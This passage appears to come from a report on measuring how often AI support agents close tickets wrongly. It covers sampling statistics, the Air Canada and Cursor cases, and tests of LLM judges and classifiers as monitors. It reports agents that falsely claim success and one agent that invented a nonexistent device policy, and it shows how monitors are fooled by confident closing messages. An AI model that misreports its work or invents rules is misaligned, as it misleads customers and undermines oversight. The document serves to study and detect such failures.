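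Whether a full review is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. Suppose checking one closed ticket takes $2 of staff time, and 30 of 800 closed tickets are silent failures. Checking all 800 costs $1,600, or about $53 per failure found if the reviewers miss nothing. That is too much for catching a wrong answer about a harmless detail, but cheap for catching a refund to the wrong account. Cost is therefore a reason not to review every ticket, but it doesn't justify reviewing almost none, or giving refunds no more attention than questions about opening hours.

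### How firms found out

In two well-known cases, customers found the error. In one, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after losing a grandmother in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already traveled, but it linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applying after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

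*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how the airline responded when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply in February 2023. An employee admitted that the wording was misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused to pay the difference. A year later the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had said and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

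By the usual measures the chatbot had done well, because it answered the question and the customer went on to buy tickets. The contradiction was one click away on the airline's own website. The airline acknowledged it after a customer had saved the evidence and kept writing for months. Other passengers may have received the same answer and given up after a first refusal, in which case their conversations would have looked like successes too. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.)

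The second case involved Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. In April 2025, users found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. Some emailed support, and an AI agent that signed its emails "Sam" told them this was expected under a new policy of one device per subscription. No such policy existed. Users posted the reply on Reddit, and some announced they were canceling. The company said publicly that the answer was wrong, and Michael Truell, one of its founders, apologized. Cursor also began labeling AI replies in its email support.

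Cursor's customers reported what looked like a fault in the software, and the agent told them it was deliberate. A customer who believed this would have stopped reporting it, and Cursor would have lost a warning about both its product and its agent. The company found out quickly because the answer affected many users at once, and its users are programmers who discuss the product in public. A wrong answer to one customer's unusual question would be unlikely to get that kind of attention.

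These cases became public because somebody complained loudly, so they can't show how firms usually discover silent failures. Wu offers a more systematic record from a very different setting, a personal-assistant system that sends digests and messages to its owner. In about 70% of the silent failures, a person noticed the problem by reading what the system had sent. The clues were often vague, such as a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that hadn't arrived the day before. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, which showed no problem during most of the incidents.

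The 70% figure is approximate and comes from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. The share for automated tests is near zero partly because the collection excluded failures that a test caught at once. The share for human readers is more informative, but the reader was also the system's owner, who knew what the output should look like and read it regularly. In automated support, the reader is a customer who may not know the firm's rules, and the people who do know them no longer see most conversations.

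Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. The checks would not have fully caught any of the incidents in advance, in 12 cases because nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Firms probably miss failures on rare customer requests for the same reason, since people write checks for mistakes they have seen or can imagine.

### Do better controls reveal more failures?

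In Sinch's 2026 survey, 74% of respondents reported withdrawing an agent. Among firms with mature controls over their AI systems, the share was 81%. This looks odd at first, because firms should have fewer rollbacks if their controls prevent failures.

One reading is that firms with good monitoring see problems that others miss. If nobody checks an agent's answers, it can keep giving wrong ones for a long time, so a firm with weak controls may have no rollbacks because it hasn't noticed any errors. This fits the other evidence that firms easily miss errors when they rely on closure rates and surveys.

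But there are other plausible explanations. Firms with mature controls may have used agents for longer, or have more of them, and so had more opportunities to withdraw one. Some may have built their controls after a bad experience, in which case the rollback came first. Firms with good procedures may also find it easier to switch an agent off, and so do it for smaller problems. And a rollback does not always follow a silent failure, because firms also withdraw agents over cost, technical faults or visible complaints.

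The survey is weak evidence for any of these readings. Sinch has a commercial interest in how firms think about AI agents, and the answers are self-reported. The difference between the mature firms and the whole sample is also modest, at seven percentage points. It would be more useful to know how many agents each firm had run and for how long, why it withdrew some of them, and whether a customer or the firm's own monitoring found the problem first.

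## How can a firm estimate the failure rate on rare cases?

To estimate its failure rate on rare cases, a firm has to review more of them than a random sample of closed tickets normally contains.

Suppose a firm's AI agent closes 100,000 tickets a month. Rare cases make up 2% of the tickets, and the agent gets 15% of them wrong, compared with 1% of the rest.

| Tickets | Closed per month | Failure rate | Silent failures |
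| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge cases | 2,000 | 15% | 300 |
| Ordinary | 98,000 | 1% | 980 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.28% | 1,280 |

The firm doesn't know the figures in the last two columns and has to estimate them.

### What a random sample shows

Reviewers who read 400 randomly chosen tickets can expect to find about five failures. A sample of this size gives a usable estimate of the overall failure rate, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 0.56 percentage points.

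The sample contains too few edge cases to estimate their failure rate precisely. On average it has eight, of which 1.2 are failures. Only 0.3% of all tickets are edge failures, so in about 30% of months (0.997^400) a review of 400 tickets would find none. If the reviewers do find one failure among eight edge tickets, the true failure rate on edge cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 47%.

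The firm could take a larger random sample, but this is expensive. To measure the failure rate on edge tickets to within five percentage points, it needs about 200 of them, and it would have to review 10,000 random tickets to find that many. At $2 a ticket, the review would cost $20,000.

### When reviewers find no failures

An AI agent may fail on many tickets even if a firm finds no failures in a sample. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen tickets are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a firm reviews 400 randomly chosen tickets and finds no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.75%.

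The n should count only tickets from the group the claim is about. If reviewers find no edge failures in 400 tickets, edge failures probably make up less than 0.75% of all tickets, which could still mean up to 750 a month. Only eight of those 400 tickets are edge cases, so n is eight for the failure rate on edge cases. The rule is too rough for samples below about 30, but an exact calculation puts the upper limit on that rate at 31%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the firm would need about 300 edge tickets with no failures.

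Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as one age group, but warns that it can make an effect nobody has observed appear more frequent than it is. At a support desk, 20 reviews of one request type with no failures give an upper limit of about 14% on its failure rate. Another type with 8 failures in 400 reviews has an estimated rate of 2%. The first type may be safe, and its limit is high only because the firm has reviewed so few cases.

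### An interval for small rates

When reviewers find a few failures in a sample of n cases, the usual textbook confidence interval is the observed failure rate p plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This interval works badly for rare events. If the sample contains no failures, it runs from zero to zero.

When failures are rare, a larger sample doesn't always make the textbook confidence interval more reliable. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when 0.5% of items are defective, it does so in 94.5% of samples of 591 items but only 79.2% of samples of 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one defect, about 15% of the total, because the upper limit of their interval is just above 0.5% at 591 items and just below it at 592.

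Wilson's interval avoids most of this trouble. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The review by Stoianov and colleagues found five critical errors in 722 segments and reported an interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. The formula gives the same interval, with a midpoint of 0.95% and a margin of 0.66 points. The textbook formula would give 0.1% to 1.3%, which understates the highest plausible error rate.

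Brown and colleagues recommend an easier method that gives similar results for samples above 40. The reviewer adds two failures and two successes to the counts and applies the textbook formula. Seven errors in 726 segments give an interval of 0.3% to 1.7%.

### Sampling edge cases separately

The firm can learn much more about edge cases by dividing its tickets into strata and sampling each stratum separately. If it reviews 200 edge tickets and 200 ordinary ones, it can expect about 30 failures among the edge tickets and two among the ordinary ones. The estimated failure rate on edge tickets is then 15%, plus or minus about five points.

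The two samples can't simply be added together, because 32 failures in 400 tickets would suggest an overall rate of 8%. Each stratum has to count in proportion to its share of the traffic. The standard formula, which *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses to estimate the failure rates of AI models, is:

overall rate = sum over strata of (N_s / N) × (f_s / n_s)

Here N_s is the number of tickets in a stratum, N is the total number of tickets, n_s is the number reviewed in the stratum, and f_s is the number of failures among those reviewed. For the invented firm, this gives 0.02 × 30/200 + 0.98 × 2/200, or 1.28%.

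Reviewing more edge cases makes the overall estimate less precise. Its standard error rises from 0.56 to 0.69 percentage points, because ordinary tickets are 98% of the traffic and the firm now reviews only half as many of them. There is a 13% chance that the 200 ordinary tickets contain no failures, in which case the overall estimate would be only about 0.3%.

A less even split avoids most of this loss:

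| Edge tickets reviewed | Ordinary tickets reviewed | 95% margin on the edge rate | Standard error of the overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 8 (random sample) | About 392 | About 25 points | 0.56 points |
| 27 | 373 | 13 points | 0.52 points |
| 100 | 300 | 7 points | 0.57 points |
| 200 | 200 | 5 points | 0.69 points |

With 100 edge tickets, the firm estimates its overall failure rate almost as precisely as with a random sample, and it also estimates the failure rate on edge tickets to within about seven percentage points. This split seems the best choice in the table for most firms. The second row gives the most precise overall estimate, but a firm could find that split only if it already knew the failure rates.

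A similar trade-off appears in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which estimates how often GPT-5.5 answers exam questions correctly. People checked 200 of its answers, grouped by the model's confidence. When they checked equally many answers from each group, the estimate had a typical error of 4.56 points. The error fell to 2.46 points when each group's share of the checks matched its share of the questions. An ideal split, based on the true error rate in each group, reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41.

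The main reason to stratify is therefore to learn about the rare group. In the invented firm, even the ideal split would reduce the number of reviews needed for an equally precise overall rate by only about 13%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar calculated maximum saving, 12.9%, when people review alongside a language model that grades some kinds of item much better than others.

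The firm must also decide which tickets are edge cases before anyone has reviewed them. It can use the request type, the tools the agent called, or a combination of facts on the account, such as a late card and a recent change of address. These labels will miss some cases. If they identify only 1,500 of the 2,000 edge tickets, the other 500 are grouped with the ordinary ones. The overall estimate is still correct on average, because the ordinary sample includes some of the missed tickets. But a manager who looks only at the labeled group will count about 225 edge failures a month instead of 300.

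### Weighting tickets with unequal chances

A firm may want more than two levels of scrutiny. For example, it might review one in ten large refunds, one in twenty edge cases and one in 500 of everything else. It can then estimate the total number of failures with the Horvitz–Thompson method, which weights each failure found by one divided by the ticket's chance of selection. A failure found in an edge case therefore counts as twenty.

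Suppose that 1,000 of the ordinary tickets are large refunds and that reviewers find the following:

| Tickets | Closed | Chance of review | Reviewed | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large refunds | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Edge cases | 2,000 | 1 in 20 | 100 | 15 | 20 | 300 |
| Other | 97,000 | 1 in 500 | 194 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
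| All | 100,000 | | 394 | 23 | | 1,360 |

The estimated failure rate is 1.36%, close to the true 1.28%. Without weights, the 23 failures in 394 tickets would give an estimate of 5.8%.

In this table the method gives the same answer as the formula for strata, but it is more flexible because each ticket can have its own probability of being selected, such as one based on a risk score. The selection software should store each probability when it selects the ticket, since the probability can be hard to reconstruct later.

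Large weights make an estimate unstable. If reviewers had found a third failure among the other tickets, the estimated rate would have risen from 1.36% to 1.86%. Weighting cannot correct for tickets that had no chance of selection, because they never appear in the sample.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that the most efficient sample concentrates on defective items, but that drawing it requires already knowing which items are defective. In practice, a firm has to choose tickets using imperfect clues about which ones are wrong, and give every other ticket some chance of being reviewed.

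### Should reviewers start with suspicious tickets?

Kaizo's *Your AI Agent Is Closing Tickets. Who Is Checking It?* advises firms, "Do not start with a random sample." Kaizo, which sells software for reviewing support conversations, recommends starting with tickets that the AI agent closed alone and the customer never answered or rated. Reviewers next check conversations that the customer abandoned, those where the customer returned within seven days, and late handoffs. They then check conversations with the firm's most valuable customers and any that involve money, policy or safety. Each pass covers a few dozen conversations.

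This is good advice for finding failures. Reviewers at the invented firm would find about 60 failures in 400 edge tickets, compared with five in a random sample.

Kaizo's argument against random samples is weaker. Kaizo argues that random sampling suits human teams because their errors are scattered, whereas an agent repeats the same wrong answer hundreds of times, so a small sample either misses the fault or contains one instance that looks like an outlier. But the chance of catching a fault depends on how many tickets it affects. If one bad rule causes 300 wrong closures a month, a random sample of 400 tickets has a 70% chance of including at least one, the same chance as with 300 unrelated mistakes. Repetition makes the reviewer's work easier, since a single example can expose the whole fault if she looks into its cause.

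Reviewers can't estimate the failure rate, however, by picking the tickets that look worst. They might find failures in 20% of the conversations they read, but this wouldn't show how often the agent fails in the rest. If they find more failures one month, the agent may have got worse, or the reviewers may have got better at choosing tickets.

Researchers who test software treat finding failures and estimating the failure rate as separate goals. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* gives each sampling method one score for the number of failures it finds and another for the accuracy of its estimated failure rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) does the same for tests of AI agents.

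A firm can pursue both goals with one review if it records each ticket's probability of selection. It counts the tickets that qualify for each of Kaizo's passes, selects some of them at random and adds a small random sample of all other tickets. A ticket can qualify for two passes, for example because an abandoned conversation was also about a refund. If one pass has a 10% chance of selecting it and the other, independently, a 5% chance, its overall probability of selection is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%, and its weight is 1 / 0.145, or about 6.9.

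Kaizo also recommends having software score every conversation. That would remove the uncertainty from sampling, but the result would then depend on how accurately the software grades.

### One faulty rule, many failures

The 300 edge failures probably have fewer than 300 separate causes, because language models' mistakes often cluster, at least in arithmetic. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on nine school math problems. They generated about 100,000 versions of each problem by changing names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures by the model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. For each of two other models, a single value accounted for most of the failures on a particular problem (86% and 81%).

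Suppose 240 of the invented firm's 300 edge failures come from one outdated rule about replacement cards for customers who have moved. In a sample of 200 edge tickets, about 24 of the 30 failures would come from that rule.

Because the firm chose the tickets at random, Wilson's interval for the current month's edge rate, 11% to 21%, is valid however the failures arose. But the interval is a poor guide to next month. If an editor fixes the outdated rule, the edge rate falls to 3%, and if another important rule goes out of date, it could rise well above 21%. For predicting future failures, the sample is closer to seven independent observations (one large fault and six other failures) than to 30.

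Linked failures also make a single month's estimate less precise if the firm selects tickets in batches. For example, if it reads every conversation from a few randomly chosen hours, an outage in one of those hours could affect many tickets at once. Statisticians measure the loss of precision by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of tickets in a batch and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same batch. If the firm reviews 20 batches of 20 tickets and r is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 400 tickets give about as much precision as 138 independent ones, and the standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.56 to 0.96 percentage points.

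Conversations with the same customer can be linked too. In the referral agent's main trial, Stoianov and colleagues allowed for this in their intervals for the closure rate and operator time. They repeatedly drew random sets of customers, kept all of each customer's conversations, and measured how much the results varied. A firm could use the same method for failures. If it has tagged them by cause or request type, it could resample those groups instead of customers.

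### When reviewers make mistakes

These intervals assume that reviewers always judge a ticket correctly. Suppose instead that they recognize 80% of failures and wrongly flag 1% of correct tickets. If they read all 100,000 tickets, they would report 1,024 real failures and 987 false ones:

| Tickets | True failure rate | Rate the reviewers report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edge cases | 15% | 12.9% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 1.8% |
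| All | 1.28% | 2.0% |

Reviewers underestimate the failure rate on edge cases because they miss real failures. They overestimate the rate on ordinary tickets because real failures there are so rare that even a few false alarms inflate the count. As a result, edge cases appear to fail about seven times as often as ordinary tickets, when they actually fail fifteen times as often.

Reading more tickets only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The firm would do better to have its most experienced reviewers reread a random selection of both flagged and unflagged tickets, to estimate how often the first reviewers flag a ticket wrongly and how often they miss a failure. The same problem arises when a language model does the first reading.

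Missed failures also weaken the conclusion from a clean sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises checking how thoroughly a study looked for harmful events before interpreting a report of zero. If reviewers recognize only 80% of failures, a clean sample of 400 tickets gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.94% instead of 0.75%. If reviewers can't see the customer's records, they can't tell how often the agent uses a wrong address, even after 10,000 clean reviews.

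### Types of request nobody has seen yet

Some edge cases will be of a type that has never appeared in the firm's samples. The Good–Turing estimate gives their approximate share of future traffic. It is the number of types that appear exactly once in a random sample, divided by the size of the sample.

Suppose the firm sorts 500 randomly chosen edge tickets by type and finds 40 types that occur only once. It can then estimate that about 8% (40/500) of future edge tickets, or about 160 a month, will be of types that aren't in the sample.

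A firm can use a sample of tickets to estimate how often the next ticket will be of a type the sample lacks. For each of the 500 tickets, it checks whether the other 499 include another of the same type. For 40 tickets, they don't. A sample of 499 tickets would therefore have missed the type of the next ticket about 8% of the time, and adding one more ticket to the sample hardly changes that chance.

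The gap matters if the firm builds a test set from the types it knows. Suppose the agent fails 15% of those tests. Even if that rate is exact for the known types, the agent could handle all of the other 8% of edge tickets correctly or fail on all of them, so the true edge failure rate could be anywhere from 13.8% to 21.8%. A random review of live edge tickets doesn't have this gap on average, because new types enter the sample in proportion to their traffic. But the sample may include only one ticket of a given type, or none, which is too few to estimate how often the agent fails on that type.

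The estimate depends on how finely the firm divides its tickets. The firm may treat "late card" as one type or divide it by kind of address and delivery company, which would produce many more types that occur only once. The method also assumes that future traffic resembles the sample, so it doesn't account for requests that follow a new product or a change in the law. If the firm labels an unfamiliar request as ordinary, that request won't be among the 500 edge tickets, so reviewers should also note unfamiliar types in the ordinary sample.

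### Failures too rare to sample

A few kinds of failure, such as showing one customer another's account, are serious enough to matter even if they happen once in 100,000 tickets. By the rule of three, a firm would need to review about 300,000 tickets and find no such failure to be reasonably confident that the rate is below that.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such events from much smaller tests. A request that produced a safe answer once might still produce a harmful one in 1% of attempts. The researchers measure this probability for every request in a test, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to estimate the highest probability among many more requests.

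The extrapolation uses a regular pattern that often appears among the riskiest requests. If p is the probability of the harmful behavior, −log p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 tickets, the riskiest 1% have a probability of at least 0.1% and the riskiest ticket has a probability of 1%. On a logarithmic scale, this is a drop from 6.9 to 4.6, or by one-third. Repeating that drop gives:

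| Tickets | −log p of the riskiest | Probability of the behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

In a month with 100,000 tickets, the firm should therefore expect at least one on which the agent would misbehave about 13% of the time, although the test contained nothing nearly as risky. (This example fits the pattern to two points for simplicity.)

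Most of the experiments concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. This is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a serious one, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones.

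The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as later requests, so a product launch could invalidate the forecast. Because it uses only the ten highest values, a few unusual requests can change the result considerably. The researchers tested forecasts for volumes up to about 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the pattern to hold at larger volumes but have not shown it.

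To run 1,000 old tickets 100 times each, a support desk would also need copies of the customer records as they were at the time, tools that don't issue real refunds, and an automatic way to judge 100,000 results. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated runs by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model. A firm that buys its agent from a vendor may be unable to do this. The invented firm can find its 15% edge rate with 200 well-chosen tickets, so it doesn't need this method. It is more useful for a failure that has never appeared in a review but would be very costly if it happened.

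Newer research tries to measure rare failures by making them more common in the test and correcting for this with weights, much as the firm does when it reviews extra refunds. Kim and colleagues began with random versions of a math problem, found the names and numbers that appeared in the failures, and made those more likely in the next round. After several rounds they estimated the failure rate, giving each failure less weight the more they had increased its chance of being tested. They also kept testing some ordinary random versions so that the weights would not become too large.

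In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than ordinary random testing for the same precision. In other cases the saving was much smaller, with one needing only 3.7 times fewer runs. The researchers could also distinguish between two models that both answered more than 99.9% of one problem's versions correctly, estimating their failure rates at 0.025% and 0.061%.

Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several attempts were wrong. This filters out random slips and concentrates the remaining failures, which increases the saving. An agent answers a customer once, so a firm should expect to gain less. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and the researchers excluded combinations of model and problem that had too few. It adjusts each name or number separately, so it may be less efficient when a failure depends on several details together, such as a card being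 late and the customer having moved.

Other recent methods apply similar ideas to harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most of the harmful requests tested, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also draws answers from a distribution in which failures are more likely and then reweights them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. They use the model's internal signals to find partly written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, and spend more of their sampling budget on those. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities as low as one in a billion and proposes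 a way to score the accuracy of such estimates.

These methods require a program that can recognize a failure. Detection is easier for a forbidden instruction or a wrong sum than for a support reply that is wrong only because of details in the customer's records. The math experiment is probably the easiest to adapt. A firm could generate requests from a template, varying the delivery status, the type of card and the date of the last address change, and run them against a test database where it knows the right outcome. To estimate the failure rate in live traffic, it would have to weight each combination by how often it occurs in real requests.

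## Can automated reviewers find silent failures?

A firm that can't afford to have people read every closed ticket can have a language model, known as an LLM judge, review them instead. In a test against known outcomes, LLM judges were only slightly better than chance at telling false successes from real ones. They have done better on narrow questions with detailed rules, and even a mediocre judge can help a firm choose which tickets people should read.

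### What an LLM judge does

An automated reviewer receives the conversation and a question, such as whether the agent completed the customer's request. Firms can also give it the agent's tool calls, their results and the relevant policy. The reviewer returns a verdict, often with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A judge usually can't look anything up, so it has to rely on the log. If an agent promised a refund but never called the refund tool, the judge can detect the false claim by checking the log. It can't detect a refund that the payment system rejected an hour after the tool returned a success, because the log shows no error. To catch the misaddressed card, the judge would have to connect the customer's remark about moving in March with the address in a tool's output.

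Confidence scores let a firm rank its tickets from most to least suspicious. A common measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A judge with an AUROC of 0.64 puts 64 of 100 such pairs in the right order.

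### Five judges, six ways of asking

Advani tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They reviewed runs with known outcomes from the τ²-bench corpus, about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Advani tested each model with five prompts, and three of them also with a version that included the full task specification.

| What the judge received | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
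| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole run | 0.478 | 0.576 |
| The run without the agent's last message | 0.521 | 0.640 |
| The whole run and a five-point checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 |
| Customer requests, tool calls and tool results only | 0.479 | 0.605 |
| The whole run, with an instruction to go through it turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 |
| The whole run and the full task specification | 0.528 | 0.632 |

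Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest in every row, and no combination scored above 0.65. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason at length before they answer, never scored above 0.573.

The last row is the most surprising because the specification listed the actions a correct agent would take, so the judge only had to compare that list with the log. Missing information can't be the main reason for the poor scores unless the logs were incomplete. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when preparing runs for a different detector. If the judges read the same shortened text, they may have missed some of the evidence.

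Faulty answer keys could also have lowered the scores, because a judge would lose points for correctly recognizing a good run that the benchmark had graded as a failure. But they can't explain the whole shortfall, since a perfect judge would still score 0.75 even if half of the supposed false successes were correct runs.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. None of them could query the database.

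### Why do judges miss false claims?

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent did the work. To test this, he compared the judges' scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. Although the agent had failed in both cases, the judges rated the honest failure as more suspicious in 70% to 82% of pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between runs that admitted failure and runs that claimed success was 0.27 to 0.36 for the three judges he measured.

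An automated reviewer like this mostly finds failures that the agent has already stated in its replies, and a firm could find many of those by searching its logs for "I cannot".

The closing message seems to be only part of the problem. When it was removed, four of the five judges improved, but by no more than 0.08, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. When Advani removed everything the agent had written to the customer, the best score was still only 0.605. The judges apparently also had trouble working out from the tool calls whether the agent had finished the job.

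Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, where judges saw only a list of the agent's calls. The best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because every run was a failure. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" each time and scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result is stronger evidence. It scored 0.27 even after the prompt reminded it that lookups alone can't change a record, which means it tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures.

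### Word counts did better

Advani also trained much simpler classifiers. They count the words and two-word phrases in a run, give less weight to those that appear in nearly every run, and learn from labeled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks not in the training data, they had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. A large neural network trained on the same labels did no better. One of the simpler classifiers took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

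In practice, a firm would have people review the most suspicious tickets. When each tool flagged 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes, and the best judge caught 13%.

These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests contained different shares of false successes. The published recall and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags one run in ten can catch at most 22% of them, even if every flag is correct. A rough correction puts the judge's recall at about 16% for the classifier's mix of runs, which is still far below the classifier's recall.

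But the classifier may owe much of its score to recognizing which kinds of request go wrong. Almost all the false successes came from the airline and the shop, while the phone company supplied 44% of the real successes. A rule that treated every airline and shop run as suspicious, and no phone-company run, would have an AUROC of about 0.71 on the whole corpus without reading a single claim. (On the judges' smaller test set, which was more evenly balanced, the classifier still scored 0.834, though it may have trained on other runs of the same tasks.)

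The classifier also does worse on unfamiliar material:

| What was new in the test | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | 0.83–0.85 |
| The model behind the agent | 0.90–0.91 |
| The business (airline to shop, or the reverse) | 0.66–0.70 |
| A newer generation of agents and benchmark | 0.73 |

The second row is higher than the first because the classifier had seen the same tasks in training. The third row is probably the most relevant to a support desk, whose products and procedures will differ from those in a public benchmark. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new business raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83, but the same examples lowered a more complex classifier's score to about chance. A firm that wants to use this method has to find dozens of its own false successes first, and those from rare requests will be the hardest to collect.

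The classifier also cannot verify a claim. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message in each of 50 honest failures so that the agent confidently reported success. This turned them into false successes, but the classifier rated only 10 of them more than 50% likely to be false successes.

Judges and classifiers make partly different mistakes, so combining them can help. A score that weighted the classifier at 75% and the judge at 25% had an AUROC of 0.855, up from 0.834 for the classifier alone.

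### Rarity and false alarms

When the classifier flagged 10% of runs, half of its flags were correct. That precision depends on how common false successes are. The classifier flagged about 5.4% of the runs that were fine, and as failures become rarer, these false alarms make up more of the total. The table assumes that its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same:

| Share of tickets that are false successes | Caught per 10,000 tickets | False alarms | Precision |
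| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 1,080 | 459 | 70% |
| 7% (as in the test) | 504 | 502 | 50% |
| 1% | 72 | 535 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 539 | 1% |

If 1% of tickets are false successes, people would read about eight flagged tickets to find each false success, compared with about 100 tickets if they read at random. At $2 a ticket, this cuts the cost per failure found from $200 to about $17. The work is still tedious, and reviewers who mostly see false alarms may stop reading carefully.

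The first row matches the failure rate on edge cases at the invented firm in the previous section. A flag on an edge-case ticket would be correct far more often than a flag on an ordinary one, which is a reason to run the check on edge cases first. But a classifier trained on few examples of a request type may well have lower recall and more false alarms on that type.

### Nubank's narrow questions

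Gupta and colleagues are more optimistic about judges. For Nubank's card-delivery agent, they used five judges, each with one specific question, such as whether the agent properly collected the delivery address before ordering a replacement card.

For each judge, three operations analysts labeled past conversations as pass or fail and explained their decisions in writing. The majority label counted as the correct answer. The researchers then wrote a short prompt for GPT-4.1-mini, which served as the judge, and a program called GEPA improved the prompt over about 500 rounds. In each round, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, read some of the judge's mistakes along with the analysts' explanations and proposed changes to the wording. The researchers set aside 30% of the labeled conversations for the final test.

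| Question | Labeled examples | Always giving the commoner answer | Short prompt | Optimized prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent fail in reissuing the card? | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Did it collect the address properly? | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Did it check the delivery data? | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Was the reply concise? | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

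With its first prompt, which was about 12 lines long, the address judge penalized agents for not collecting an address even when nobody needed a new card or the customer had confirmed the address on file. The optimized prompt is about 80 lines long and has the judge decide, in order, whether the customer needs a replacement, whether the bank is sending a physical card, and whether the customer has explicitly confirmed the address on file. If she has not, the agent must request each part of a new address.

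This judge should catch the card that went to an old address if the agent ordered it without asking, but it would pass the agent if the customer had agreed to "the address on file" without realizing it was out of date.

Some of the tests are small. The address judge was tested on 27 conversations (30% of 90 examples) and got 24 right, an accuracy of 88.9% with a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 96%. The paper's much narrower margins describe how much the result varied when the researchers reran the judge on the same examples. Accuracy also doesn't show how many of the errors were missed failures and how many were false alarms. The paper gives no accuracy for the fifth judge, which had the question closest to silent failure, whether the agent resolved the matter completely.

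The optimized prompts also made different models agree with each other more. Gupta and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the question about reissuing cards, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 was 0.109 with the short prompt. After optimization, kappa exceeded 0.7 for most pairs of models and reached 0.95 for GPT-5 and o3. This suggests that the prompt had become clear, but models can agree and still be wrong. On the same question, the optimized judge disagreed with the analysts 18% of the time.

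The researchers released successive versions of the agent and compared the judges' scores with live results. Versions with fewer failures in offline tests tended to get better customer ratings and hand over fewer conversations. The two versions that improved most cut the average failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and had the largest gains in customer ratings.

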